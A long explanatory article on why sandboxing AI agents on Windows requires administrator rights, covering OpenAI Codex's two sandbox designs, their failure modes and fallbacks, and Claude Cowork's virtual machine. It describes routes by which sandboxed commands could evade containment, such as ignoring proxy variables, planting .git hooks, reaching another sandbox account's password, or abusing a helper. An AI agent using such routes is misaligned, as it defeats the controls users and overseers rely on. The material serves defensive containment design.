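# Administrator rights for installing safety controls on AI agents

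## Why confining an AI agent can require administrator rights

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer. The model, which usually runs in a data centre, generates a command. Software on the user's machine then runs the command and sends back the result. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use this process to read and edit a project's files, run its tests and install the packages it needs. Models make mistakes, and the text they read can contain an attacker's instructions. Developers therefore often run agents in a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and networks a program can reach.

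Some of the strongest sandboxes require changes that affect the whole computer, such as adding an account, a firewall rule, a background service or a driver. Operating systems let only users with administrator rights make these changes. On Linux and macOS, those rights belong to an account named root. A company that wants to ship a safer agent may therefore have to ask its customers for much more power over their computers than the agent would need for its work.

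### What an agent inherits from its user

The kernel, the core of an operating system, checks each program's request to open a file or a network connection. The outcome depends mostly on the principal, the account or identity to which the system grants permissions, and very little on what the program is for. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls the principal the "unit of accountability". Each file or folder has an access control list, which specifies which principals may use it and how (for instance, reading but not writing).

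On a personal computer, the principal is normally the person who signed in. At sign-in, Windows creates an access token, which records who the user is and what they may do. According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, programs pass that token on to the programs they start. If Alice starts an agent, the agent opens a command shell, and the shell runs a Python script, all three have Alice's token and the kernel treats them all as Alice. OpenAI engineer David Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex by default "can do everything the user can do". For most people, that includes reading saved passwords and private keys, deleting documents, and sending any of this data to a stranger's server, all without exploiting a flaw in the operating system.

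Agent makers build a first safeguard into the agent, usually a prompt that asks the user before a risky command runs. Anthropic distinguishes these permission prompts, which control whether an action runs, from isolation, which restricts what a running command can reach. The difference matters because a user can approve a harmless-looking command, such as running a project's tests, without knowing what the test code will do.

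A limit on an AI agent works only if the agent can't remove it. If the agent runs as Alice, it can usually undo anything she can undo without entering a password. It can edit a settings file in her home folder or stop a filter that runs under her account. One way to prevent this is to put the limit where her account can't normally change it, but that takes a program with more power than Alice has. This creates a bootstrapping problem, because reducing the agent's power may first require giving an installer more power than either the agent or the user has.

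### Giving up permissions without an administrator

A program can often give up its own permissions for good, so the problem does not always arise. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes the Linux feature of the same name that lets a program do this. The program first lists the kinds of action it wants the kernel to govern, such as writing files or opening network connections. It then adds rules for the exceptions, for example to allow reading and executing anything under the system folder `/usr`. Once the program has the kernel enforce these rules, the kernel blocks every governed action that no rule allows, both for the thread that requested enforcement and for everything that thread starts afterwards. The program can add further restrictions but can never remove one. An agent's launcher can restrict itself this way and then execute the model's commands, which still run as Alice but cannot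 escape the restrictions.

Any ordinary process may restrict itself with Landlock, because Landlock can only deny access that the normal checks would have allowed, never grant more, so other users of the machine aren't harmed. However, some programs run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them. One is `sudo`, the standard Linux and macOS command for running something as root. If a restricted process started such a program, the program would run as root under restrictions its author never planned for, and the caller might trick it into misusing root's power. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Landlock therefore requires an unprivileged process to first set a flag, `no_new_privs`, which stops it from gaining privileges by running another program.

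A program that restricts itself with Landlock can give up all web traffic but cannot keep access to only one website, because Landlock's network rules refer to port numbers. Linux also offers the user namespace, a compartment in which a process has root's powers without having them over the rest of the machine. Creating one has needed no special privilege since Linux 3.8, according to Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, though Salaün points out that a process inside one can reach more of the kernel's code, and so more of its bugs. macOS has a built-in sandbox, Seatbelt, that agents can use. Wiesen found nothing on Windows that did the same job for an agent out of the box, which is why so much of the argument about administrator rights concerns Windows.

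### Changes that only an administrator can make

When a safeguard needs more than self-restriction, it has to alter something that other people and other programs share.

**Creating an account.** A separate account makes the agent a separate principal, so access control lists and firewall rules can single it out. Windows Firewall can match a rule to a user or a program file but, as Wiesen found, not to one particular run of Python that an agent started, and Codex now runs its commands under separate accounts. Windows lets only members of the Administrators group create accounts. Microsoft's *Local Accounts* says that an administrator can also assign rights and permissions, and can take control of the computer's resources at any time. A new account outlasts the program that created it, so malware with this power could leave itself a way back in. Microsoft's *Understand UAC elevation prompts*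 lists viewing another user's folders as an administrator task, so an installer that gives the agent its own account must also give that account access to the files the agent is meant to work on.

A firewall rule can stop an agent from sending data out, whatever program it uses to try. On Windows, every user can read the firewall's settings but only administrators can change them, according to Microsoft's *About Windows Firewall with Advanced Security*. Without this restriction, an agent running under a user's account could delete any rule that the user could delete. When someone without administrator rights answers the firewall's prompt about a new program, Windows creates rules that block the program whichever button they press, Microsoft notes. On Linux, the permission that covers the firewall also covers network interfaces and routing tables, so a program allowed to block one agent's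 traffic could also redirect everyone's.

**Registering a system service.** A service is a program that the operating system starts, often at boot, before anyone has signed in. A safeguard might need one to manage virtual machines or to keep watch when the agent's main program is closed. Microsoft's *Service Security and Access Rights* explains that control of services should be limited to administrators because the right to reconfigure a service includes the right to change which file the system runs. Somebody with that right could substitute their own program, and Windows might then run it under LocalSystem, an account with extensive power over the whole machine.

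**Enabling virtualisation.** A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, with its own kernel. Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available for Claude Code. An agent that becomes root inside the virtual machine is not root outside it, and would have to find a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine to get out. That software relies on special processor features and works at the same level as the real kernel or below it, so turning it on changes how the whole computer runs. On Windows, this requires an administrator. In OpenAI's *Windows* guide, the first step in installing WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux in a light virtual machine, is to open a command window as administrator. Starting Linux afterwards does not require this step.

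**Loading a kernel monitor.** A monitor inside the kernel can see every file that programs open and every connection they make, including those that an agent might try to hide from an ordinary logging tool. But code inside the kernel is also free of the kernel's checks. Microsoft's *Load and unload device drivers* warns administrators not to give the right to load drivers to anyone "that you do not want to take over the system". The warning dates from Windows Server 2003 and is still apt. Even an administrator's approval may not be enough. Under Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, which took effect with an April 2026 update, a computer that has passed an evaluation period loads only drivers that Microsoft has certified or placed on a list of reputable older ones. To switch the policy off, someone has to restart the machine and change its firmware settings by hand. Microsoft chose this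 requirement so that malware running as administrator could not switch the policy off.

### Elevation, once or for good

Elevation means running a program with administrator rights after someone entitled to grant them has approved. On Linux and macOS, a user typically puts `sudo` before a command and enters a password. Windows shows a User Account Control (UAC) prompt. Even people with administrator accounts on their own computers see this prompt. Microsoft explains that Windows gives them two tokens at sign-in, an ordinary one for everyday programs and an administrator one that it holds back until they approve its use. An agent they start normally therefore gets the ordinary token. People with standard accounts have to enter an administrator's password at the prompt instead of just clicking yes.

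The UAC prompt identifies a program and its publisher but doesn't list the changes the program will make. Approving it gives the program the full administrator token. Someone who approves it because an agent needs a firewall rule also allows the program, for as long as it runs, to create accounts, install services and do anything else an administrator can do. Linux divides root's power into several dozen separate permissions, called capabilities, to limit the damage a compromised program can do. The division is uneven, however, and one capability, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, has accumulated so many powers that the Linux man-pages suggest calling it "the new root".

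It is therefore important to distinguish setup-time authority, the power to install a safeguard and set its initial rules, from run-time authority, the power that the agent and its safeguard have during ordinary use. A well-designed product can need a great deal of authority briefly during setup and very little afterward. In Codex, for example, a separate setup program requests administrator rights, and the main program never has them. Claude Code applies the same principle to the agent itself. On Linux and macOS, it will not start as root if the user has turned off its permission prompts.

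Both choices follow the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They reasoned that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine for possible misuse. The principle is a reason to set up an agent's sandbox with a small installer that makes a few specific changes and exits.

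If a product has to start virtual machines on demand or watch the kernel continuously, some part of it needs administrator rights even after installation. Usually this part is a privileged helper, a small program or service that keeps administrator rights so that the main application does not need them. The helper takes requests from the main application, which runs as the user, but the agent often runs as the user too. If the helper cannot tell legitimate requests from ones the agent has forged, it becomes a confused deputy, using its administrator rights on the agent's behalf. The more privileges the helper has, the more harm this can do. Microsoft's *LocalSystem Account* states that most services do not need the privileges of LocalSystem, and it points developers to two weaker accounts.

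A one-time elevation leaves no lasting target of this kind, so in that respect it is clearly better where it is sufficient. But a program that has the administrator token for ten seconds can install a service that keeps administrator rights for years. "One-time" describes only how long the installer has those rights, and the user still has to trust the company that wrote the installer about what the installer leaves behind.

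### When the administrator step fails

Setup can fail for several reasons, which call for different remedies even if the user sees much the same error message.

A user who has administrator rights may still refuse the prompt, perhaps because they have been told for years to be suspicious of such prompts. Refusing is a reasonable response to a program that requests control of the whole machine. The company behind the program can make refusal less likely by explaining the request or asking for less control.

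Other users don't have administrator rights, and many of them are following Microsoft's advice to use a standard account for everyday use. They need someone else's password, so a better explanation on the screen doesn't help them. Whether they can get the password depends on who that person is. It may be a parent in the next room, or a university laboratory administrator who won't answer until Monday.

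An organisation's policy may also block the change. Administrators can set Windows to deny all elevation requests from standard users automatically, so the user gets an "access denied" message instead of a password prompt. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control* guidance, most organisations that give their staff standard accounts use this setting to reduce calls to the help desk. So the refusal need not mean that anyone at the company has considered the agent and decided against it. Policy can also interfere after an administrator has approved the setup. OpenAI lists computers that forbid new local accounts or firewall changes among the common causes of failed setup. It also describes a case in which setup creates the accounts but Windows policy denies them the kind of sign-in they need to run anything, which only the organisation's IT staff can fix.

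A product that cannot install its safeguard can fail closed, by not running, or fail open, by running without it. The sample code in Salaün's guide to Landlock fails open. If the kernel does not support Landlock, the program prints an error and continues, because a developer cannot know which version of Linux each user has, and protecting some users is better than protecting none. That makes sense for a document viewer whose author wants an extra layer of protection against bugs, but less sense for an agent that a user has left unattended because they expected it to be sandboxed. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a tool that can wrap the whole of Claude Code in a sandbox, does not start if its settings file is invalid. Codex offers a weaker sandbox as a fallback when it cannot install the safeguard it prefers.

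Saltzer and Schroeder argued that systems should fail closed. If a mechanism that grants access breaks, people lose access and complain, so somebody soon finds the fault. A fault in a mechanism that blocks access can stay hidden for a long time because everything keeps working. This applies to sandboxes, since an agent without one still edits files and runs tests as before.

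## OpenAI's Codex: one administrator approval, with a weaker fallback

OpenAI built two Windows sandboxes for Codex. The first needed no administrator rights, but programs could ignore its network limits. The second needs an administrator's approval during setup, and Codex falls back on the first when it can't complete that setup.

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, the Windows version had no sandbox. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read a file, or turn on Full Access mode, which let Codex run everything unsupervised. Codex also recommended that people who wanted more automation install WSL. It stopped doing so in November 2025, according to *Commit Graph* (2026), a mirror of Codex's public code history.

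Codex's default rules fall between those extremes. The agent can read files almost anywhere, write only inside the workspace (the folder where the user started it), and reach the internet only with the user's permission. On macOS and Linux, the operating system already enforced these rules on every command and any program it started, and OpenAI wanted the same on Windows.

### The Windows tools OpenAI rejected

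Wiesen first looked at AppContainer, Windows' native sandbox. It provides strong isolation, but Microsoft designed it for apps whose needs the developer can list in advance. Nobody can write that list for a coding agent, which may run a shell, Git, Python, package managers and build tools that its developers didn't anticipate.

Windows Sandbox would have run all those tools. It is a virtual machine that starts with a fresh desktop and erases everything inside when closed. But the developer's project, tools and settings are on the real computer, so OpenAI would have had to set up the virtual machine and connect it to them. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox, which ruled it out for many of the people OpenAI wanted to reach.

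The third candidate, Mandatory Integrity Control, needed no administrator. Windows gives processes and files an integrity level, such as low, medium or high, and a process can't write to anything above its own level, even if the access control list allows it. Codex could have run commands at low integrity and relabelled the workspace as low, so that the commands could write to the workspace but not to the rest of the disk. But the label applies to every program on the computer. Any other low-integrity process, such as a document viewer that an attacker has taken over, could then write to the developer's source code, which the developer would later run with ordinary rights. Wiesen thought this much riskier than adding permissions for one sandbox alone, which is the approach OpenAI used.

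### The unelevated sandbox

OpenAI's developers added a first version to Codex on 30 October 2025, behind an experimental setting. It used two Windows features available to any user's program.

Windows identifies each user, group and sign-in session by a security identifier, or SID. An access control list is a list of SIDs and their permissions. A SID in the list doesn't have to belong to anyone, so a program can make up a synthetic SID and grant it access to a folder without affecting any real account.

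The other is the write-restricted token, an access token that also carries a second list of SIDs. When a process with this token tries to write to a file, Windows makes two checks:

1. The user who owns the token must have permission to write there.
2. At least one SID on the token's second list must have permission too.

Reading requires only the first check. Codex combined the two features as follows, again with Alice as the user:

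1. Codex creates a synthetic SID called `sandbox-write`.
2. It gives that SID permission to write, execute and delete in the workspace, and in any other folders that Alice has listed as writable.
3. It denies the SID write access to three subfolders of the workspace: `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.
4. It starts each command with a write-restricted copy of Alice's token. The second list contains Everyone (a built-in group that covers practically all users), Alice's sign-in session and `sandbox-write`.

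Alice can normally change permissions on her own project folder and start a program with fewer rights than she has, so neither step requires a UAC prompt.

The third step protects files that a sandboxed command could use to get around the sandbox later. The `.git` folder, for example, can hold scripts that Git runs automatically, outside the sandbox and with all of Alice's rights, when she next saves her work. Codex originally had a similar gap because it kept the file recording its synthetic SIDs inside the workspace, where a sandboxed command could overwrite it. OpenAI's developers moved the file to Alice's home folder on 17 November 2025.

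Having Everyone on the second list caused a larger problem, because the second check also passes for any folder on the disk that lets Everyone write to it. From 20 November, according to *Commit Graph*, Codex added entries to such folders that explicitly deny its synthetic SIDs access. Windows applies denials before permissions, so these entries block access even though Everyone has it. But Codex has to find the folders first, and the search its developers had introduced two weeks earlier stopped after two seconds. OpenAI still tells users who see a warning about these folders to consider removing Everyone's write access, because the sandbox can't fully protect those folders.

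The network limits were much weaker because, without the firewall, Codex could only change environment variables, settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. Many programs check `HTTPS_PROXY` to see whether to send web traffic through an intermediary, so Codex pointed it at a dead address on Alice's own computer. A second variable made Git's SSH connections fail immediately. Codex also put a folder of dummy `ssh` and `scp` scripts where Windows would find them before the real programs. Ordinary developer tools would then fail to connect, and Alice would have to approve the connection.

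Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". A program can ignore the variables, run the real `ssh` by its full path, or open a connection directly. Malicious code would do this on purpose, but many harmless programs would also bypass the protection because their developers wrote their own networking code and never checked for a proxy.

The prototype had other drawbacks. Changing permissions across a big workspace could be slow, the new permission entries stayed on the developer's disk, and any change to the sandbox's rules could mean rewriting those entries. Wiesen accepted these drawbacks to get a custom sandbox. A weak network limit was harder to accept, because a sandboxed command could read nearly everything Alice could, and only the network limit stopped it from sending her files to a stranger.

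### Why a firewall rule could not single out the agent

Windows Firewall works inside the operating system, where a program can't simply ignore it. Adding a rule requires administrator rights, but even with them OpenAI couldn't have written a rule that fitted the prototype. A firewall rule has to match some property of the traffic or the program sending it, and Wiesen found that no available property singled out the agent's commands.

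A firewall rule couldn't target the synthetic SID, even though every sandboxed command carried it, because Windows Firewall doesn't match rules against the second list on a restricted token. It does match rules against users, but the commands ran as Alice, as did her browser and email, so blocking Alice would have taken her whole session offline.

Matching on the program file was no better. A rule against `codex.exe` would have blocked Codex itself, which needs the internet to reach its model, but not the Git and Python processes it started. A rule against `python.exe` would also have blocked the Python programs Alice ran herself. Blocking by port or address was unsuitable too, because OpenAI wanted to stop one group of processes from connecting to anything while leaving ports such as 443, which encrypted web traffic uses, open to other programs.

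OpenAI solved this by running the commands under a separate account instead of Alice's. A firewall rule blocking that account would cover all of the commands and nothing else. Creating an account also requires an administrator, so OpenAI gave up its aim of avoiding elevation. Administrator rights alone would not have been enough, because the firewall also needed a separate identity to match.

### The elevated sandbox

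OpenAI calls the second design the elevated sandbox. The name is confusing because only the setup runs with administrator rights, while the agent's commands run under accounts with fewer rights than Alice's. The sandbox doesn't require the agent to have administrator rights, but a user can grant them separately. OpenAI tells people who need this to start the Codex app with "Run as administrator", and the agent then inherits those rights.

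Setup creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Firewall rules block all outbound connections from the first and don't restrict the second. Commands still get a write-restricted token whose second list has the same kinds of SID, so the limits on writing work much as before. But the first check now applies to the sandbox account instead of Alice's.

**Storing the passwords.** Codex needs the sandbox accounts' passwords whenever it starts a command, so setup saves them, encrypted with a Windows service called the Data Protection API. At first, only the user who had encrypted them could decrypt them. That failed when setup was approved with one account and Codex ran under another, as happens when an employee needs someone else's administrator password. *Commit Graph* records that on 22 January 2026 OpenAI's developers switched to a mode in which any user of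 the computer can decrypt the passwords, and moved the file to a folder the sandbox accounts can't read. That folder's permissions are now the passwords' main protection. If a command running as `CodexSandboxOffline` got the password for `CodexSandboxOnline`, it might be able to sign in to that account, where no firewall rule applies.

**Restoring read access.** A new Windows account can't normally read another user's profile, the folder that holds their documents, settings and other files. OpenAI wanted the agent to read whatever Alice could, so setup grants the sandbox accounts read access to her profile and to common system and program folders. This can take a long time, so Wiesen's team moved it to the background. Until it finishes, PowerShell may be unable to start in Alice's project, because it needs to read every folder on the path to the project. Codex works around this by creating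 a temporary link to the project in the sandbox account's own profile.

The separate setup program, `codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe`, does all the work that needs administrator rights, which keeps those rights away from `codex.exe`. The separation also keeps Windows-only code out of Codex on other systems and lets slow setup work continue after the main program closes. Wiesen describes no service or other component that keeps administrator rights after setup.

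Codex needed an additional program to start commands under another account. OpenAI originally planned for `codex.exe` to sign in to the sandbox account, make a restricted token and start the command with it. Windows allowed the first two steps but did not reliably allow the last. An ordinary program can start a process with a restricted version of its own token, but it lacks the privilege needed to use another account's token.

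OpenAI split the job between two programs. `codex.exe` starts `codex-command-runner.exe` as the sandbox account, using a different Windows function, which accepts a user name and password. The runner then makes a write-restricted copy of its own token and starts the command with that copy.

*Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) calls the runner an "elevated helper", but the runner has no administrator rights. It does have more freedom than the commands it starts, and a command that managed to replace it could skip the restricted token. In March 2026, OpenAI's developers began copying the runner into the user's `.codex` folder to fix failures on some computers. They let the sandbox accounts run the copy but not change it. They left the setup program in the folder where Windows had installed it, which makes sense because someone who replaced that program might get their own code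 run as administrator the next time Alice clicked yes.

### What setup leaves on the computer

Most of these changes have to last, or Alice would face a UAC prompt every time she used Codex. Together, Wiesen, OpenAI's Windows guide and *Commit Graph* describe the following:

- two local accounts and a group that contains them, with changes to the registry and to folder settings that hide the accounts from view;
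- firewall rules that block outbound connections from `CodexSandboxOffline`;
- changes to local security policy that the sandboxed commands need;
- read permissions on Alice's profile and on the main Windows and program folders;
- write permissions on each workspace, and denials on protected subfolders and on folders that Everyone can write to;
- a file of encrypted passwords.

OpenAI hid the accounts to keep them out of users' way. IT departments may not welcome this, because attackers also create hidden accounts, and an administrator who finds two of them has good reason to investigate.

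The read access to Alice's profile is the most sensitive item. It gives the agent little new access, because commands in the unelevated sandbox run as Alice and can already read her files. But two more accounts can now read a folder that Windows normally keeps from other users, and one of them can also use the internet. If Alice approves network access for a command, she has to trust that command with whatever it can read.

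In February 2026, OpenAI's developers made an exception for a few folders, including `.ssh`, where developers keep their server login keys. They did so because the SSH program shows a warning when other accounts can read its keys. The exception also stops commands in the elevated sandbox from reading the keys, but commands in the unelevated sandbox run as Alice and can read them.

The same month, the developers added a setting that restricts reading to chosen folders. At first, Codex on Windows would not run with this setting because neither sandbox could enforce it. OpenAI later made it work in the elevated sandbox, but Codex still would not run with it in the unelevated one. A separate account therefore helps with the firewall and, if someone chooses the narrower setting, with confidentiality too.

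Until 3 February 2026, all of Alice's projects shared one synthetic SID. Once Codex had worked in a project, the SID's write permission there remained after the session ended, so a command running in a second project could write to the first. Codex now gives each workspace its own SID.

OpenAI's Windows guide explains how to set up and repair the sandbox but gives no steps for removing it.

### One Python test in both sandboxes

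Suppose Alice asks Codex to run her project's tests. One of them writes `results.txt` in the workspace and then opens a direct connection to a server abroad. The code that opens the connection came with a package she had installed.

In the unelevated sandbox, `codex.exe` starts Python with a write-restricted copy of Alice's token. When Python tries to create `results.txt`, both permission checks pass because Alice and `sandbox-write` can both write there, so the file is created. The test then opens its connection. It doesn't use the proxy variables, so Codex's dead address doesn't block it. Windows treats the test as one of Alice's programs going online, and the connection succeeds.

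In the elevated sandbox, `codex.exe` starts the runner as `CodexSandboxOffline`, and the runner starts Python with a restricted token. Setup has given both the sandbox accounts and the synthetic SID permission to write in the workspace, so Python creates `results.txt` as before. The connection fails because the firewall rule applies to the account, regardless of program or port. Any program that Python starts runs under the same account, so the rule applies to it too.

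A few variations show where the two designs differ:

| What the test tries | Unelevated sandbox | Elevated sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Write to Alice's Documents folder | Fails the second check | Fails |
| Change files in `.git` | Fails | Fails |
| Read Alice's SSH keys | Succeeds | Fails, since February 2026 |
| Download a package with a tool that obeys the proxy variables | Fails | Fails |
| Open a direct connection | Succeeds | Fails |

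Both sandboxes stop a careless agent from overwriting the wrong files. The last row matters most if someone is trying to steal data, and OpenAI needed an administrator for that one.

### When setup fails

OpenAI lists a declined UAC prompt as one cause of failed setup. The others are the policy restrictions described earlier, on new accounts, firewall changes and sign-in rights. Alice can't fix any of these herself.

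When policy blocks the sign-in that the sandbox accounts need, users see Windows error 1385. Setup appears to have worked, and the problem shows up only when commands fail to start. If only some machines are affected, OpenAI suggests comparing policies between machines.

OpenAI's own code caused some of the failures. Until 20 January 2026, elevated setup didn't work on non-English versions of Windows because the code looked for built-in groups such as Users and Administrators by their English names.

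Codex offers the unelevated sandbox when setup of the elevated one fails. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) dates this fallback to version 0.80.0, released that January. In that version, Codex asked to set up the elevated sandbox when a user chose agent mode. If the user declined or setup failed, it offered the unelevated sandbox, which the developers called "degraded". A new command, `/elevate-sandbox`, let the user try again later.

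In February the developers removed the read-only option from that screen, which left the elevated sandbox, the older one or quitting. They also relabelled the two sandboxes "default" and "non-admin". "Non-admin" is accurate, but someone who sees only the label could easily miss that a program can get around the network limit. Codex can also switch to the unelevated sandbox by itself. OpenAI's guide has an entry for people who discover this has happened, and it calls that sandbox a useful fallback but "not the preferred long-term enterprise configuration". A setting called `allowed_sandbox_implementations` limits which of the two sandboxes Codex may use, according to Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a summary of one OpenAI developer's code changes. That should let employers rule out the fallback.

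When setup fails, Codex keeps most of its file protection, but its network protection comes close to failing open, since well-behaved tools stop working while hostile code gets through. Employees with locked-down company laptops are among the people most likely to end up with this fallback. Policies meant to protect company data can therefore leave an agent that reads that data with a weaker barrier to the internet.

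OpenAI can measure how often people refuse administrator approval. Codex used to record a cancelled UAC prompt as a setup failure, but since 2 February 2026 it has counted cancellations separately.

Users on OpenAI's forum describe other failures, though these individual reports can't show how common a problem is, since people whose sandbox works have little reason to post. One user without administrator rights on Windows 11 Home, running Codex version 0.135.0, reported Windows error 740, which means that a program requires elevation. Codex reruns its setup program during ordinary use to refresh the sandbox's permissions. The user expected this refresh to need no elevation, but Windows refused to start the program. The user suspected that the program was requesting administrator rights it didn't need for a refresh, and suggested splitting it in two.

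The unelevated fallback failed on the same computer with a different error. Later in the thread, version 0.137.0 seemed to work, and another person reported no trouble from 0.139 onwards.

In August 2026 another user reported, in *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails; Computer Use and Node REPL unusable*, that no sandboxed command would start, even after a complete reinstallation, although both sandbox accounts existed and were enabled. A third user, in *Codex Desktop for Windows*, traced a similar failure to Windows denying access to the setup program.

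In all three cases the command never ran, so Codex failed closed. This is safer, but it leaves the user unable to work. The August user found that "elevated commands" still ran, which probably means commands that Codex runs outside the sandbox after approval. A user in that position can either approve commands one at a time or turn on Full Access, the same choice Windows users had in September 2025.

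Even a working setup can have side effects, because some programs on a computer belong to one user only. The author of *Codex tip*, another forum post, kept seeing "Access denied" errors and blamed the Microsoft Store version of PowerShell, which installs itself separately for each user and may not run under a sandbox account. The author's remedy was to install PowerShell for the whole computer and then to run this command in an administrator's terminal:

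`codex sandbox setup --elevated --current-user`

The command lets somebody complete the administrator step before the agent is needed. That could help companies, which OpenAI allows to distribute the Codex app through the Microsoft Store. Installing the app doesn't by itself set up the elevated sandbox, so an employee without administrator rights can get stuck at the UAC prompt. The option `--current-user` suggests that the command prepares Codex for whoever runs it, which suits people who administer their own computers better than an IT department working from a different account.

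Anyone who can't use either Windows sandbox can run Codex in WSL2, where it uses its Linux sandbox. Installing WSL2 also requires administrator rights.

### Microsoft's containers as a replacement

Much of this setup exists because Windows had no suitable sandbox for an agent. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced an early preview of one, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), and OpenAI's developers connected Codex to it that September. Navigara reports that users can choose MXC in Codex's settings, and that Codex then treats the sandbox as ready and skips the older setup prompts.

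If a user selects MXC outright, commands fail on computers that don't support it. The `prefer_mxc` setting instead uses MXC where Windows supports it and otherwise keeps the user's existing sandbox. OpenAI introduced this setting turned off by default.

MXC can't yet do everything that Codex's own network controls can. It lets sandboxed programs and other programs on the same computer connect to each other, and Codex can't turn this off. A sandboxed command might reach a database that Alice is running on her laptop. Codex rejects any configuration that combines MXC, Codex's managed network controls and a ban on these local connections. Employers can't use `allowed_sandbox_implementations` to exclude MXC because, as Navigara notes, it governs only the two older designs.

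OpenAI has continued to maintain the older setup. Version 0.170.0, released on 18 November 2026, included a fix that preserves file permissions when Windows sandbox setup runs repeatedly, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

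## Claude Cowork on Windows: a virtual machine that needs a system service

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. People use it to sort folders, turn receipts into expense reports and build spreadsheets without opening a terminal. On Windows, Cowork runs its commands inside a virtual machine, which requires an administrator to approve switching on a Windows feature and installing a service. Without that approval, Cowork doesn't run on that computer, though the user can still use the rest of the Claude app. Anthropic doesn't offer a weaker sandbox as a fallback, whereas OpenAI does for Codex.

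Fewer people now use this local design, because in October 2026 Anthropic moved new tasks on its personal plans to its own servers. Organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans can still run Cowork on their employees' computers.

### What runs inside the virtual machine

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because it wanted a limit that didn't depend on the user's judgement. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally relied on permission prompts, and *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, May 2026) reports that users approved roughly 93% of them. Those developers could read the commands they were approving, but Cowork's users include people such as accountants, who usually can't tell whether a shell command deletes temporary files or last year's invoices.

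The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent in the virtual machine, including the agent loop, the part of the program that sends the conversation to the model and acts on the reply. Nothing outside the virtual machine could make an exception, so neither a malicious instruction nor a careless click could make a command run outside it. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork froze and couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the computer itself and kept only code execution in the virtual machine.

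Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the resulting division. It also covers local MCP servers, which are small programs that use the Model Context Protocol to connect an agent to other software, such as a database.

| Part of Cowork | Where it runs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and code that Claude writes | Linux virtual machine | The hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), with further filters inside |
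| Agent loop, including its tools for reading and writing files | Directly on Windows | Permission checks in Anthropic's app |
| Local MCP servers | Directly on Windows | Permission checks in the app; administrators can turn these servers off |

Suppose Ben, an accountant, connects a folder called Receipts and asks for an expense report. The agent loop lists the files in the folder. Claude writes a Python script to add up the totals, and the loop sends the script to the virtual machine, which has its own Linux kernel and file system. The script can access Receipts and Cowork's own `.claude` folder there, but nothing else on Ben's disk. It can't open the tax returns in his Documents folder, for example, because that folder doesn't exist inside the virtual machine. Ben's saved credentials also stay outside the virtual machine.

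The script can still ruin the receipts, since Ben gave Cowork that folder to work on. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering three kinds of access to a connected folder: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. If the script became root inside the virtual machine, it could disable some of the filters there. Two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms work outside the Linux kernel and would keep working.

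The virtual machine doesn't limit the parts of Cowork that run on Windows. When the agent loop reads a file directly, only Anthropic's permission check keeps it to the connected folders, because Windows lets any program Ben runs read his other folders. Local MCP servers are a bigger gap, because Anthropic now treats them like any other software Ben might install, so a malicious one could do whatever Ben can. Anthropic moved them out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine updated and sometimes needed to communicate with other programs on the computer. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, an organisation's limits on network access don't apply to them either. Computer use, a feature that lets Claude click and type in the user's own programs, has no sandbox, as Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*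 points out.

If the virtual machine can't start, Cowork's file and web tools still work, and the file tools keep their usual limits. Any attempt to run code fails with the message "workspace unavailable", and Cowork doesn't fall back to running the code directly on Windows.

Isolation also hides the agent from the people responsible for the computer. Many companies use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors computers for signs of an attack. To EDR software running on Windows, Cowork's virtual machine appears as a single opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators run their EDR software inside the virtual machine as well, but this feature is still in beta.

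### Installing the feature and the service

To run Cowork's virtual machine, the computer's processor must support virtualisation, and the option must be turned on in the firmware. Windows also needs the Virtual Machine Platform component. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude Desktop for Windows* gives a command for enabling it, which only an administrator can run. The component takes effect only after a restart, and the user has to choose Restart because Windows' Fast Startup feature can leave the virtualisation services uninitialised after an ordinary shutdown.

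The other administrator step installs the Claude VM Service, which runs Cowork's virtual machine in the background. Anthropic ships the service and the app in one MSIX package, a Microsoft format that normally lets people install a program just for themselves. But Windows registers the service only if the installer has administrator rights. Otherwise it rejects the whole package with error 0x80073D28, so users can't install the app without the service.

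Ben's company gave him a standard account, so he can't complete either step. If Virtual Machine Platform is off, the app shows an "Additional setup needed" card with an Enable button. Clicking it tries to run PowerShell as an administrator, which Ben can't approve. If he runs Anthropic's installer and can't provide an administrator's password, it offers to install Claude without Cowork. He can then chat with Claude in the desktop app but can't use Cowork there.

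People who do have administrator rights still need enough memory and disk space. Anthropic advises IT departments to plan for at least 8 GB of memory and about 20 GB of free disk space. According to Neowin's *Claude on Windows is eating up massive amounts of RAM*, users complained that after they tried Cowork once, the app started a 1.8 GB virtual machine at every launch, even if they only wanted to chat.

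**Windows Home.** Third-party installation guides disagree about whether Cowork works on the Home edition of Windows. Some list the full Hyper-V feature, which Home lacks, as a requirement. Anthropic's documentation requires only Virtual Machine Platform, which Home has. Anthropic's *Installation and setup* lists Windows 10 version 2004 or later, including Windows 11, and excludes no edition. The name Hyper-V probably adds to the confusion because Microsoft uses it for both the hypervisor, which Cowork uses, and optional tools for managing virtual machines, which Cowork doesn't require.

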